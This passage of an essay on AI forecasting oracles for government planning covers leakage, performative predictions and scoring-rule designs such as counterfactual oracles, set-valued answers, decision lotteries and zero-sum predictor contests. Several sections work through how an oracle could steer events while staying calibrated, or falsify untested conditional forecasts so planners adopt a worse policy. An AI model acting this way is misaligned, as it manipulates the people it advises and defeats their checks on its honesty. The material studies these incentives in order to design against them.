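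Speed and price may matter more to a planner than a small difference in accuracy. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters takes a week and costs over $10,000, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. For the price of eight superforecaster forecasts, a ministry could ask thousands of questions about a treaty.

### Training on questions with known answers

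Developers can train a model directly on forecasting. They take a question whose outcome is already known, give the model only information published before that outcome, and ask for a probability. A scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a reward, and training makes high-reward forecasts more likely. Over thousands of questions, the model can learn which evidence to trust and how confident to be. Unlike a person, it can also repeat a question as often as its developers like with no memory of earlier attempts.

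The gains look real but moderate. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that Mantic, another startup, trained an openly available model this way and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8. That put it level with Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model of late 2025. Lightning Rod's trained model had a Brier score of 0.179 on questions held back from its training, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model without that training.

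Testing or training a model on past questions risks leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. The outcome may appear in the model's original training text. A search engine may return an article with the wrong date, or an old page that someone has since updated. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't solve the problem. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to answer as if they lacked it.

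Even a little leakage can change the ranking when scores are close. On past ForecastBench questions, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 (lower is better). If leaks let a system answer 3% of such questions perfectly, its average would improve by about 0.003, the whole gap between the two. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but one forecast may draw on many results. Leakage in training also rewards the wrong skill, since a model that finds the answer in a misdated article gets a higher reward than one that reasons well from incomplete evidence.

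Another claim that an AI outperformed human forecasters depended on a statistical correction to its forecasts. A language model beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better), but only after its developers applied Platt scaling, which adjusts probabilities to undo habitual over- or underconfidence. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999, and nobody applied the same correction to the crowd. The result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

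### From months to decades

Live tournaments avoid leakage, but developers have to wait for the outcomes. In 30 years, a developer can test and improve a system 120 times using questions that resolve in three months, but gets only one result from 30-year questions, by which time the system is long obsolete. The Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at Mantic who thinks people still have an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

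Some skills that tournaments reward, such as using past frequencies and keeping probabilities consistent, should carry over to forecasts over longer periods. Others, such as finding specialized news sources, probably won't, because those sources don't report on events decades away. According to Telling the Future, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

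Favoring the status quo helps with three-month forecasts but can mislead over 50 years. Metaculus reminds its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has about a 0.5% chance of collapsing in the next three months, but a 64% chance over 50 years. If the yearly chance is 1%, the 50-year chance is 39%, and if it is 3%, the 50-year chance is 78%. That difference would matter a great deal to a planner, but it would be hard to detect with three-month questions, since the chance of collapse in that time is below 1% in every case. Two forecasters could therefore have almost identical tournament scores but give very different 50-year forecasts for the treaty.

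The best direct evidence on long horizons is the study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues described earlier, in which specialists did well at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years but found border changes harder to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls it the "lone bright spot" in long-range research, and notes that even if the result generalises, it is evidence only about people.

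Researchers could test long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by training a model only on text from before, say, 1990 and scoring its predictions for the following 25 years. They would have to keep every later document out of the training text, and there is far less digital text from before 1990 than from after it. The test would also cover only one run of history. Even a thousand questions about 1990 to 2015 would not be independent trials, because events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union affect so many of the answers at once.

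Better training may not overcome some of the limits. Weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere magnifies small disturbances. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately adds only two days of useful forecasts, and adding two weeks would require measurements 128 times as accurate. If parts of politics behave like this, with an assassination or a laboratory accident changing what follows, even a vastly better predictor could forecast only somewhat further ahead.

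Some quantities are less sensitive. A forecaster who can't predict the weather on a given day next July can still say that July will be warmer than January. Population may be similarly stable, because it depends on many separate events. Nobody knows how much of world politics is predictable in this way. AI forecasters could help to find out. If forecasts stopped improving even as the systems got better, that would suggest the limit lies in the world rather than in the systems.

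New inventions are hard to predict for a different reason. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict the growth of their own knowledge, because to predict a discovery in detail they would already have to make it. A forecaster in 2028 can reasonably expect DNA synthesis to get cheaper, but to say exactly how people will make DNA in 2070, they would have to work out the method themselves. A superhuman oracle might work out some future inventions, but it would still have to predict which ones people will develop and how they will use them.

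According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, that year. These misses could be a single large error that affects many related questions. They could also mean that starting from past frequencies, which works well elsewhere, fails when a technology is improving quickly. The second possibility is worse for long-run planners, whose hardest decisions are expected to come with transformative AI.

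### Forecasting and proposing good options

Planning requires both thinking of options worth considering and forecasting how they would turn out. A system that forecasts well may be poor at thinking of options, and one that suggests ingenious agreements may be unable to tell which would survive a change of government. The two skills can come from different systems or from people.

Tournaments measure only forecasting, and mostly in its simplest form. Choosing between policies requires conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if a government adopts a given policy. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested these in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts it consulted a year later still thought AI systems were worse at them than top superforecasters. Cassi disagrees about its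 own system. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the company says it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, but sales don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

Simulated crises test strategy more directly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them, yet at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give way. But the models were playing leaders in a contest, so the games show little about what advice they would give a president. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and newer models may play differently.

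A good result in such a game is hard to define. A simulation's designers choose what counts as success. Expert judges could rate the advice instead, but they might favour plans that sound like their own, or rate a bad plan highly because it is written persuasively. Telling the Future cites AI solutions to open mathematical problems as a reason to take AI forecasters more seriously, but success in mathematics is weaker evidence of skill in policy, where no proof can settle whether an idea works.

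A government could get better evidence by testing an adviser on smaller decisions that many people face. It might give the adviser's proposals for reducing hospital waiting times to 50 randomly chosen health authorities, leave 50 others to plan as usual, and compare the results after three years. That would measure whether the proposals helped, regardless of who thought of them or how convincing they sounded. A government could not run an equivalent trial for a world treaty or the settlement of other star systems.

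## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A bot that predicts Tesla's deliveries in a forecasting tournament has almost no effect on how many cars Tesla delivers. A government's oracle would affect the outcomes it predicts, because officials would consult it in order to act on its answers. Researchers use the term performative prediction for a forecast that changes the likelihood of what it predicts once people read it.

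When a forecast can change what it forecasts, it is not obvious which answer counts as correct. Scoring rules that normally reward honesty can then reward misleading answers.

### Answers that stay true after people hear them

Suppose officials ask how likely a serious accident is at one of the country's virus laboratories next year. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance is 0.30. If it announces a risk, laboratories take precautions, and a higher figure makes them take more. Let f(p) be the chance of an accident once the oracle has announced p, and suppose that for any p up to 0.6

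f(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p

A forecast of 0.30 is correct until it is announced, but announcing it cuts the true risk to 0.15, half the forecast. Announcing 0.15 is also inaccurate, because the laboratories then take fewer precautions than after hearing 0.30, and the risk is 0.225.

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it, which means f(p) = p. Here the self-consistent answer is 0.20, since 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. An oracle could find it by repeatedly correcting its draft. Starting from 0.30, it would try 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.1875, each half as far from 0.20 as the one before.

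If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the true probability, at least one forecast is self-consistent. The true probability can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts how Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem of this kind in 1954 to answer claims that correct public predictions of social events were impossible.

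When people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no correct answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a hypothetical government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the outbreak and doing nothing always allows it. Any forecast above 50% is then wrong because no outbreak comes, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because one does. The oracle could instead give one forecast for a country that distances and another for a country that doesn't, although only one of the two would ever be tested.

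### Choosing among answers that would all come true

Some questions have several self-consistent answers. Heitzig describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. An answer of 0.1 would drive away money and effort and make the chance 0.1, while an answer of 0.9 would attract both and make it 0.9. An answer of 0.8 would also come true, but it is unstable, because announcing slightly less than 0.8 would make the true chance lower still, and announcing slightly more would make it higher still.

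Nothing about the start-up favours one of these answers over the others, so whatever picks the number also largely decides whether the company survives. This makes the answer closer to a decision about the company than to the forecast the founder asked for.

An oracle that can choose like this repeatedly could steer events without ever giving a wrong probability. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a move up equals the chance the oracle announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. The oracle could announce 75% whenever the number was below some target and 25% whenever it was above, which would keep the number near the target without showing up in a check of the oracle's calibration.

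Many questions in long-run planning are like the founder's. Treaties, alliances and currencies all survive partly because the people who rely on them expect them to.

### Why scoring for accuracy is not enough

When an oracle has several correct answers to choose from, scoring it for accuracy can give it an incentive to choose some over others, which makes having several more worrying.

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, a condition that, as Boeken and colleagues note, McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If the forecast does affect the outcome, the expected Brier score of an announcement p is

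(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

where a lower score is better. The first part measures how far the announcement is from the truth. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the event has a 50% chance. Ordinarily the forecaster can't change the second part, so it can only improve its score by being more accurate. An oracle with influence can also improve its score by making the event more predictable, even if that makes the forecast less accurate.

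The table shows the effect for three reactions. The first applies to the laboratory accident. The other two could apply to the collapse of the DNA treaty, where a higher forecast chance of collapse makes members more likely to leave.

| True probability after announcing p | Self-consistent answer and its expected score | Best-scoring answer and its expected score | True probability after the best-scoring answer |
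|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 − 0.5p | 0.20, scoring 0.160 | 0.275, scoring 0.149 | 0.1625 |
| 0.20 + 0.5p | 0.40, scoring 0.240 | 0, scoring 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 + 0.5p | 0.60, scoring 0.240 | 1, scoring 0.200 | 0.80 |

In the first case, the oracle scores best by exaggerating the danger, which frightens the laboratories into being safer and therefore more predictable. In the second, it scores best by telling everyone that the treaty cannot collapse, when the true chance is 20%. Both errors happen to make the bad outcome less likely. In the third, the best-scoring answer is that collapse is certain, which raises the chance of collapse from 60% to 80%. The oracle moves events towards whichever outcome is easier to predict, regardless of which is better for people. That would make it an agent in the sense used earlier.

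The founder is no better off. With the reaction that Heitzig uses for the start-up, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for 0.8. Announcing 0 or 1 would score better still, at 0.05, even though the true chance of success would then be 5% or 95% respectively. The score therefore favours extreme answers, but it is the same whether the oracle predicts ruin or success. A trivial feature of the oracle's training could determine which one it announces.

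Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how large the errors can be when a forecaster knows how people will react and picks the report with the best expected score. They show that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the only self-consistent report can score worse than another report. If reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

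The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Let L be the most that the true probability can change for each unit of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, their results imply that:

- The best-scoring report is at most L/2 away from the true probability that follows it.
- If L is below 1, the report is also at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from the self-consistent answer.

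If L is 0.1, both limits are about five percentage points, which many planners could accept. If L is 0.5, as in the table, the limits are 25 and 50 points. The 50-point limit would allow an announcement of 0 or 1 when the self-consistent answer was 0.5. In simulations, the worst cases reached these limits for every L up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random reactions to questions with five possible outcomes, and found that errors of more than five or ten points were common. These are toy models with simple reactions, so they show that the errors can be substantial, but not how large they would be for a real treaty.

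A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rule can keep the forecaster's best report within any chosen margin of the truth. But such a rule must penalize the same mistake far more near some probabilities than near others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the margin shrinks. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model of yes-or-no questions that includes audits.

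Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the truth, so that the oracle gains nothing from a more predictable outcome. For a yes-or-no event, an unbiased estimate of the squared gap requires at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast, but a treaty collapses or survives only once. Every self-consistent answer would also have a gap of zero, so the founder's three answers would tie.

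Training can avoid the incentive if it never rewards the oracle for the effects of its answers. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that hold the event's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, then let people react to the new forecast, and repeat. The drafts about the laboratory moved this way, from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.225 and on towards 0.20. If several answers are self-consistent, the starting point determines which one the process reaches. A draft of 0.4 for the start-up would fall to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.1, while a draft of 0.85 would climb to 0.9. The result is still arbitrary, but the oracle isn't choosing it to improve a score.

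Developers who train forecasters on past questions, as described in the previous section, already largely avoid giving them an incentive to influence outcomes, because a model can't change past outcomes. The incentive appears when developers score a widely read oracle on events its own answers have influenced, and use those scores to improve it.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, and it works as follows:

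1. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random process decides whether an erasure event, E, happens. The chance might be 1 in 100.
3. If E happens, the answer stays hidden for good. An automated system waits to see what happens in the world, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, and pays the oracle a reward R.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets nothing and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

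The oracle's reward is therefore R' = I_E R, where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a 1% chance of erasure, its expected reward is 0.01 times the score it expects if nobody reads the answer. Multiplying every score by 0.01 doesn't change which answer is best, so the oracle still does best by being accurate about the case where E happens. In that case its answer can't change the probability of the event it is forecasting, so a proper scoring rule gives it the highest expected score for reporting the probability it believes.

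If asked about the laboratory, the oracle would answer 0.30. It gets no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it would gain nothing by frightening people into making the laboratories safer or by persuading an official to give it internet access. This argument assumes that the oracle cares only about this reward and can't tamper with the automated scoring.

The drawback is that the oracle forecasts a world in which it advised nobody. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did. A company that would have made 6 with no visible forecast made 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once people saw it. During training, the network's error fell to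 zero for the forecasts that nobody saw, but not for the ones people read.

Heitzig objects that anyone who has read the answer knows its premise is false. An official who hears "0.30" still needs to know how dangerous the laboratories will be now that everyone has heard it. The objection is strong if she wants to know what will happen, but weaker if she wants to know how bad things would be without a new warning. The 0.30 figure is useful for the second purpose, and she could work out the effect of precautions separately.

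Even then, the oracle's baseline may differ from the one a planner has in mind. A government whose answer is erased might still sign the treaty, postpone the decision or commission a study, and the oracle has to predict which. If officials want to know whether a policy works, they have to arrange for someone to try it when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment works is useful only if people actually test it after an erasure.

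Officials must also be willing to go without advice. After an erasure they can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. A government could accept that for a question about next month's exports, but much less easily for a decision about engineered pandemics, and officials would be most tempted to cheat when the stakes were highest. Training would also be slow, because at a 1% erasure rate a hundred questions yield about one scored answer, and a question about 2077 couldn't be scored until 2077.

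### LawZero's treatment of announced answers

The Scientist AI design still makes predictions about the world in which people read the answer, but it separates predicting the effects of an announcement from deciding what to announce. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to treat an announced answer as an intervention, a change from outside that has effects, rather than as evidence about what has already happened.

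Suppose the predictor has to estimate the risk of an accident given that the system announces a 60% risk. If it treated the announcement as evidence, it might infer that the announcement was based on something alarming, such as a leak last month, and raise its own estimate. Instead, it treats the announcement as an intervention, so it infers nothing about last month and considers only how the laboratories and everyone else would respond.

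The predictor can then estimate f(p) for any answer the system might give. In the laboratory example, it would predict a risk of 0.25 after an announcement of 0.10, 0.20 after 0.20, and 0.15 after 0.30. The scaffold around the predictor can search for an announcement that equals the risk predicted to follow it, and would find 0.20. Training never rewards or penalises the predictor for the announcement's effects, which is part of a wider approach to training it without a stake in events.

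If no answer matches, the scaffold can announce the one with the smallest gap, which helps when that gap is small. In the Covid-19 example, its best option is to announce about 50%. That forecast would still be wrong by 50 percentage points, so withholding it would probably be better.

If several answers would each be accurate once announced, the scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one criterion, preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, where readers' reactions would make 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 accurate once published. By this criterion the scaffold would announce 0.1. Few people would want it to announce 0.9, since that would probably cause a run.

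But the scaffold would then be choosing an answer for its effects, so the system as a whole would be acting as an agent towards its readers, even if the predictor inside it was not. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and argue that any such agency is at least explicit and open to inspection. That is an advantage over an oracle whose preference for some answers is hidden in its training. But the scaffold also requires someone to decide what counts as harm, which is harder for a treaty that protects some people at others' expense than for a bank run.

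Depositors may also learn that the scaffold prefers reassuring answers. A forecast of 0.1 might then reassure them less, and some might withdraw their money anyway. The predictor would have to account for this when estimating f(p), and 0.1 might no longer be self-consistent.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

Heitzig proposes removing the choice. His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a rule fixed in advance determines the set.

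Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it, along with the probability that would result if the oracle gave no answer. Several sets may satisfy this, but he proves that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. A weaker rule, requiring only that the true probability fall within the set once people have heard it, would always allow the range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative. In the start-up example, it would also allow either 0.1 or 0.9 alone, so the oracle would still have to choose between them.

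To build the set, the oracle can start with the probability if it gives no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result if people heard any combination of the numbers collected so far, and repeats this until it finds no new numbers. If the answer has to be an unbroken interval, then under certain assumptions it runs from the probability with no answer to the self-consistent answer that someone would reach by starting there and asking repeatedly.

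In the second reaction in the table, the chance that the treaty collapses is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The formula doesn't cover the case where the oracle gives no answer, which may differ from announcing zero, so suppose that the chance is also 0.2 in that case. Asking repeatedly gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on towards 0.4. The oracle reports an interval from 0.2 to 0.4.

Heitzig's theorem requires that f has no jumps and never falls as p rises, and both are true here. It also requires that the reaction to a range stays within the span of reactions to the single numbers in it. Announcing 0.2 would lead to a true chance of 0.3 and announcing 0.4 would lead to 0.4, so to meet this condition, announcing the range from 0.2 to 0.4 must lead to a chance between 0.3 and 0.4. That holds if diplomats respond to the midpoint, which gives 0.35. It fails if the range alarms them more than any single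 number in it would. The formula doesn't show which would happen, because it describes only how people respond to single numbers. Heitzig supports the proposal with proofs and a worked example rather than tests on real readers.

The laboratory example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because f falls as p rises. If the assumption about ranges holds, building the interval directly gives 0.15 to 0.30. This interval contains the self-consistent answer, 0.20, but doesn't distinguish it from the other values.

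The treaty interval is wider than it needs to be. Once people have read it, the true chance can't be below 0.3. The interval extends down to 0.2 only because the rule also counts the chance if the oracle gives no answer. A careful reader could narrow the interval to between 0.3 and 0.4, apply the same reasoning to the narrower range, and eventually arrive at 0.4. Since 0.4 was the only self-consistent answer, the oracle had no choice among answers that it could abuse, and announcing 0.4 would have been more helpful.

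A set is more useful when there are several self-consistent answers, but it can then be very wide. In Heitzig's worked version of the start-up, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered values up to 0.40, but not 0.8 or 0.9. A second rule, which includes every self-consistent answer, gives the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. Both stop the oracle from choosing among the self-consistent answers, but the designers' choice of rule determines whether the founder hears that a high chance of success is possible.

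A wide interval is much less useful to a planner. If a government would prepare a replacement for the treaty only if the chance of collapse was above 30%, it can't decide from an answer of 20% to 40%. If a rival draft has an interval of 30% to 50%, the two overlap and the government can't be sure which is safer. It could plan for the top of each interval, much as Heitzig suggests for a safety check that decides whether to release an AI's answer. But that would count against any policy that depends on confidence, because such a policy could go very well or very badly depending on what people expect.

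The interval's width does carry some information. In the treaty example, it comes entirely from how people might respond to the forecast, not from uncertainty about the treaty's other strengths and weaknesses. A wide interval therefore suggests that public commitments from the main members would make a large difference. An official who mistook it for ordinary uncertainty might order more research, which wouldn't narrow it.

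Both Heitzig's rule and LawZero's scaffold depend on knowing f(p) for announcements that the oracle never makes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since people can observe the outcome only for the announcement they receive. If the oracle announces 0.4 and the treaty survives, nobody finds out whether it would have survived after an announcement of 0.2.

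## Comparing policies when only one will be tried

A government deciding whether to sign the DNA treaty needs a conditional forecast for each option. It will see the outcome of only the option it chooses, so nobody can score the other forecast.

Conditional forecasts can help when announcing a single forecast would change the outcome, as in the example about Covid-19 and social distancing. But they also let the oracle influence which option the government picks, as Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

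### A false forecast that nobody can check

Suppose policy A would succeed with probability 0.70 and policy B with probability 0.05. The planner adopts whichever policy the oracle forecasts is more likely to succeed. The developers then score the oracle's forecast for that policy with the Brier rule, where a lower loss is better.

If the oracle reports both numbers honestly, the planner adopts A, and the oracle's expected loss is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. If it reports 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, the planner adopts B, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The false report cuts the oracle's expected loss by more than three-quarters but leads the planner to adopt a policy with a 95% chance of failing.

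The oracle's record would look excellent. In 100 such decisions, about five of the adopted policies would succeed, as it had forecast, whereas about 70 would have succeeded if it had been honest. The only false number is the 0.01 for A, which is never tested because A is never tried.

The oracle has an incentive to get the more predictable policy adopted. With A at 0.70, it would gain by getting B adopted whenever B's true chance was even slightly below 0.30. As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster removes this incentive if the planner always takes the option with the best forecast and the rule ignores which outcomes people prefer.

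This behaviour could arise even if developers train only on past questions. Hudson lists other possible causes, including economic competition between systems. For example, if governments kept buying forecasts from whichever company had the best record on adopted policies, they would favour oracles that steered them towards policies with predictable outcomes.

### Decision markets

The incentive remains even with many forecasters. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on the result of each option. The planner adopts the option with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel all bets on the others. In one version, each trader earns a reward for improving on the previous trader's forecast.

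*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the second an 80% chance. A trader thinks the chances are 70% and 80%. If she reports those figures, the manager hires the second developer and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved that forecast. If she instead reports less than 70% for the second developer, the manager hires the first, and she expects a reward for correcting the 60% figure.

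Later traders may have no reason to undo the damage. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a case from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives two options an 80% and a 30% chance of success, and a trader believes the true figures are 80% and 75%. She reports 81% for the second option so that the planner will adopt it and she can expect a reward for a large correction. Another trader with the same beliefs would gain nothing by moving 81% back to 75%, because the planner would then adopt the first option, whose forecast was already right.

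### Choosing at random

A planner can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by sometimes adopting an option at random. In the method from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), the planner gives every option some chance of adoption, picks one by lottery, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance the chosen option had.

Suppose the planner gives the policy with the higher forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance.

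| How the planner chooses and scores | Expected loss if the oracle is honest | Expected loss if it reports 0.01 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the higher forecast | 0.210 | 0.048 |
| Lottery, with ordinary scores | 0.194 | 0.111 |
| Lottery, with scores divided by the chance of adoption | 0.258 | 0.734 |

With a lottery alone, the oracle still gains by making A the unlikely option. Dividing each option's score by its chance of adoption removes that gain. If A has a 10% chance of adoption, its loss counts ten times as much when A is adopted, so its expected contribution is the same as if the planner always tested it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If every question might be marked, and the less likely ones carry proportionally more weight, students have no reason to neglect any.

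Every option must have some chance of adoption, since a forecaster has no incentive to be accurate about an option that the planner will never try. The chance can be very small, but the scores then become erratic. If an option has a one in a thousand chance, the oracle's loss is usually zero, but it is a thousand times the ordinary loss when the planner tries that option. In a market, this exposes the organisers to enormous payments. Developers training an AI would need a very large number of decisions before the average loss became a reliable measure of accuracy, and no government makes thousands of comparable decisions about world treaties.

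Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a manager who hires a slower developer because of a lottery is "simply not credible". The objection is much stronger for irreversible policies, because humanity couldn't make up for a ruinous choice later, as a company can for a bad hire. Even if one option would permanently end any chance of governing space settlement, the planner would have to give it some probability of being chosen. If that probability were one in a thousand, a government that made 100 such decisions would have about a 10% chance of adopting a ruinous option at least once.

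A fake lottery wouldn't work either. If officials would ignore a draw that selected a disastrous policy, the chance of their adopting it is zero, and an oracle that predicts people well would predict this.

The planner could score the oracle on something it can observe whichever option it chooses. A town deciding how high to build a flood wall can do this, because the river's highest level shows roughly how a wall of any height would have performed. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that an adviser does best by recommending honestly when the outcome used for scoring doesn't depend on the advice. Treaties lack such a measure. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests forecasting observable proxies for each option's consequences, which lets the planner choose without a lottery. A government might run both treaty drafts through the same inspection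 exercise before choosing, and score the oracle on the results. But this would reward accurate forecasts of the exercise, and the exercise could be a poor guide to the following 50 years.

### Paying the oracle for good results

A planner who refuses to gamble can instead make the oracle's reward depend on success. Chen and Kash describe a rule of this kind from Othman and Sandholm, which amounts to giving the oracle a bonus of 1 if the adopted policy succeeds and subtracting the Brier loss. An honest oracle then expects a reward of 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 if A is adopted. It would expect only 0.05 − 0.0475 = 0.0025 from getting B adopted, so it has no reason to undermine A.

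In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when the planner always follows the expert's recommendation, every suitable rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the planner's project. Suppose a share pays 1 if the policy succeeds, and the price rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first two shares. An oracle that gives policy A a 70% chance of success keeps buying until the price reaches 0.70. It pays 0.49 in total for 1.4 shares and expects them to pay 0.98, a profit of 0.49. This is the bonus rule in another form. The planner can infer the oracle's estimate from the number of shares it buys, and the profit gives the oracle a reason to recommend the best policy.

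Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that these rules can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how much benefit to expect from it, which may be less than the planner wants to know. Suppose one draft would certainly do a moderate amount of good, while another is equally likely to do twice as much good or none. Both have the same expected benefit, so no rule of this kind can reward the oracle for saying which kind of draft it is recommending. The planner also cannot let any expert profit if the project fails, so it cannot pay a sceptic for correctly predicting failure.

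Hudson objects that the planner must also put a value on every outcome. This is hard for a treaty that affects people not yet born, and some outcomes might change what the planner values or whether it can report honestly. An oracle that held shares in the treaty would gain if officials later relaxed their definition of success.

A more basic problem for an oracle is that choosing its advice to make a policy succeed would make it an agent. Its interests would then match the planner's only as far as the shares measure what the planner wants, and oracles were meant to avoid depending on such a match.

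A planner could divide the work so that only one expert has a stake. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, one expert chooses the option and receives a share of the benefit, while another forecasts the result. The second expert has no influence over the choice, so the planner can score it for accuracy in the ordinary way, but the first expert is still an agent.

### Setting predictors against each other

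Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against one another. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always sum to zero. In the simplest version, the planner judges each option by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it, then adopts the option with the best such forecast.

Suppose two predictors both report 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. The planner adopts B and both score zero. But if one of them switches to the honest 0.70 for A, the planner adopts A, and the honest predictor's expected loss is 0.476 lower than its rival's. A predictor that exaggerates by reporting 0.90 for B will get B adopted, but its expected loss will be 0.7225 higher than that of a rival that reported 0.05. A predictor also gains no advantage by making events more predictable, because that makes forecasting easier for its rival too.

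Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the planner adopts the best option and all the predictors forecast its result honestly. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The planner doesn't have to state its values in advance or adopt anything at random, though forecasts for rejected options may still be inaccurate. To get honest forecasts for some of those too, it can use a lottery limited to options it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, which lets it exclude a policy that might end in catastrophe.

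The options must still be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about restaurants without saying what he would order, which leaves the predictor free to influence the meal. Similarly, "sign the treaty" leaves open how strictly the government will enforce it. Specifying these details creates many more options, but Hudson shows that the planner can search them by repeatedly discarding half, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 versions of a treaty.

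The main theoretical weakness is the assumption that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose two predictors know that B would succeed with probability 0.70. The first also knows that A's chance is 0.60, but the second thinks it is 0.30. If both report what they believe, the planner adopts B and they tie. If the first reports 0.71 for A, the planner adopts A, and the first expects to beat the second by about 0.08. It gains by getting the worse policy adopted because it knows more about that policy than the second does, much like the trader in the hiring example. The second predictor might learn to anticipate this, but Hudson's proof doesn't cover such cases. Two copies of one model would have more similar information, but they would also share mistakes, and neither gains an advantage in the contest when both are wrong in the same way.

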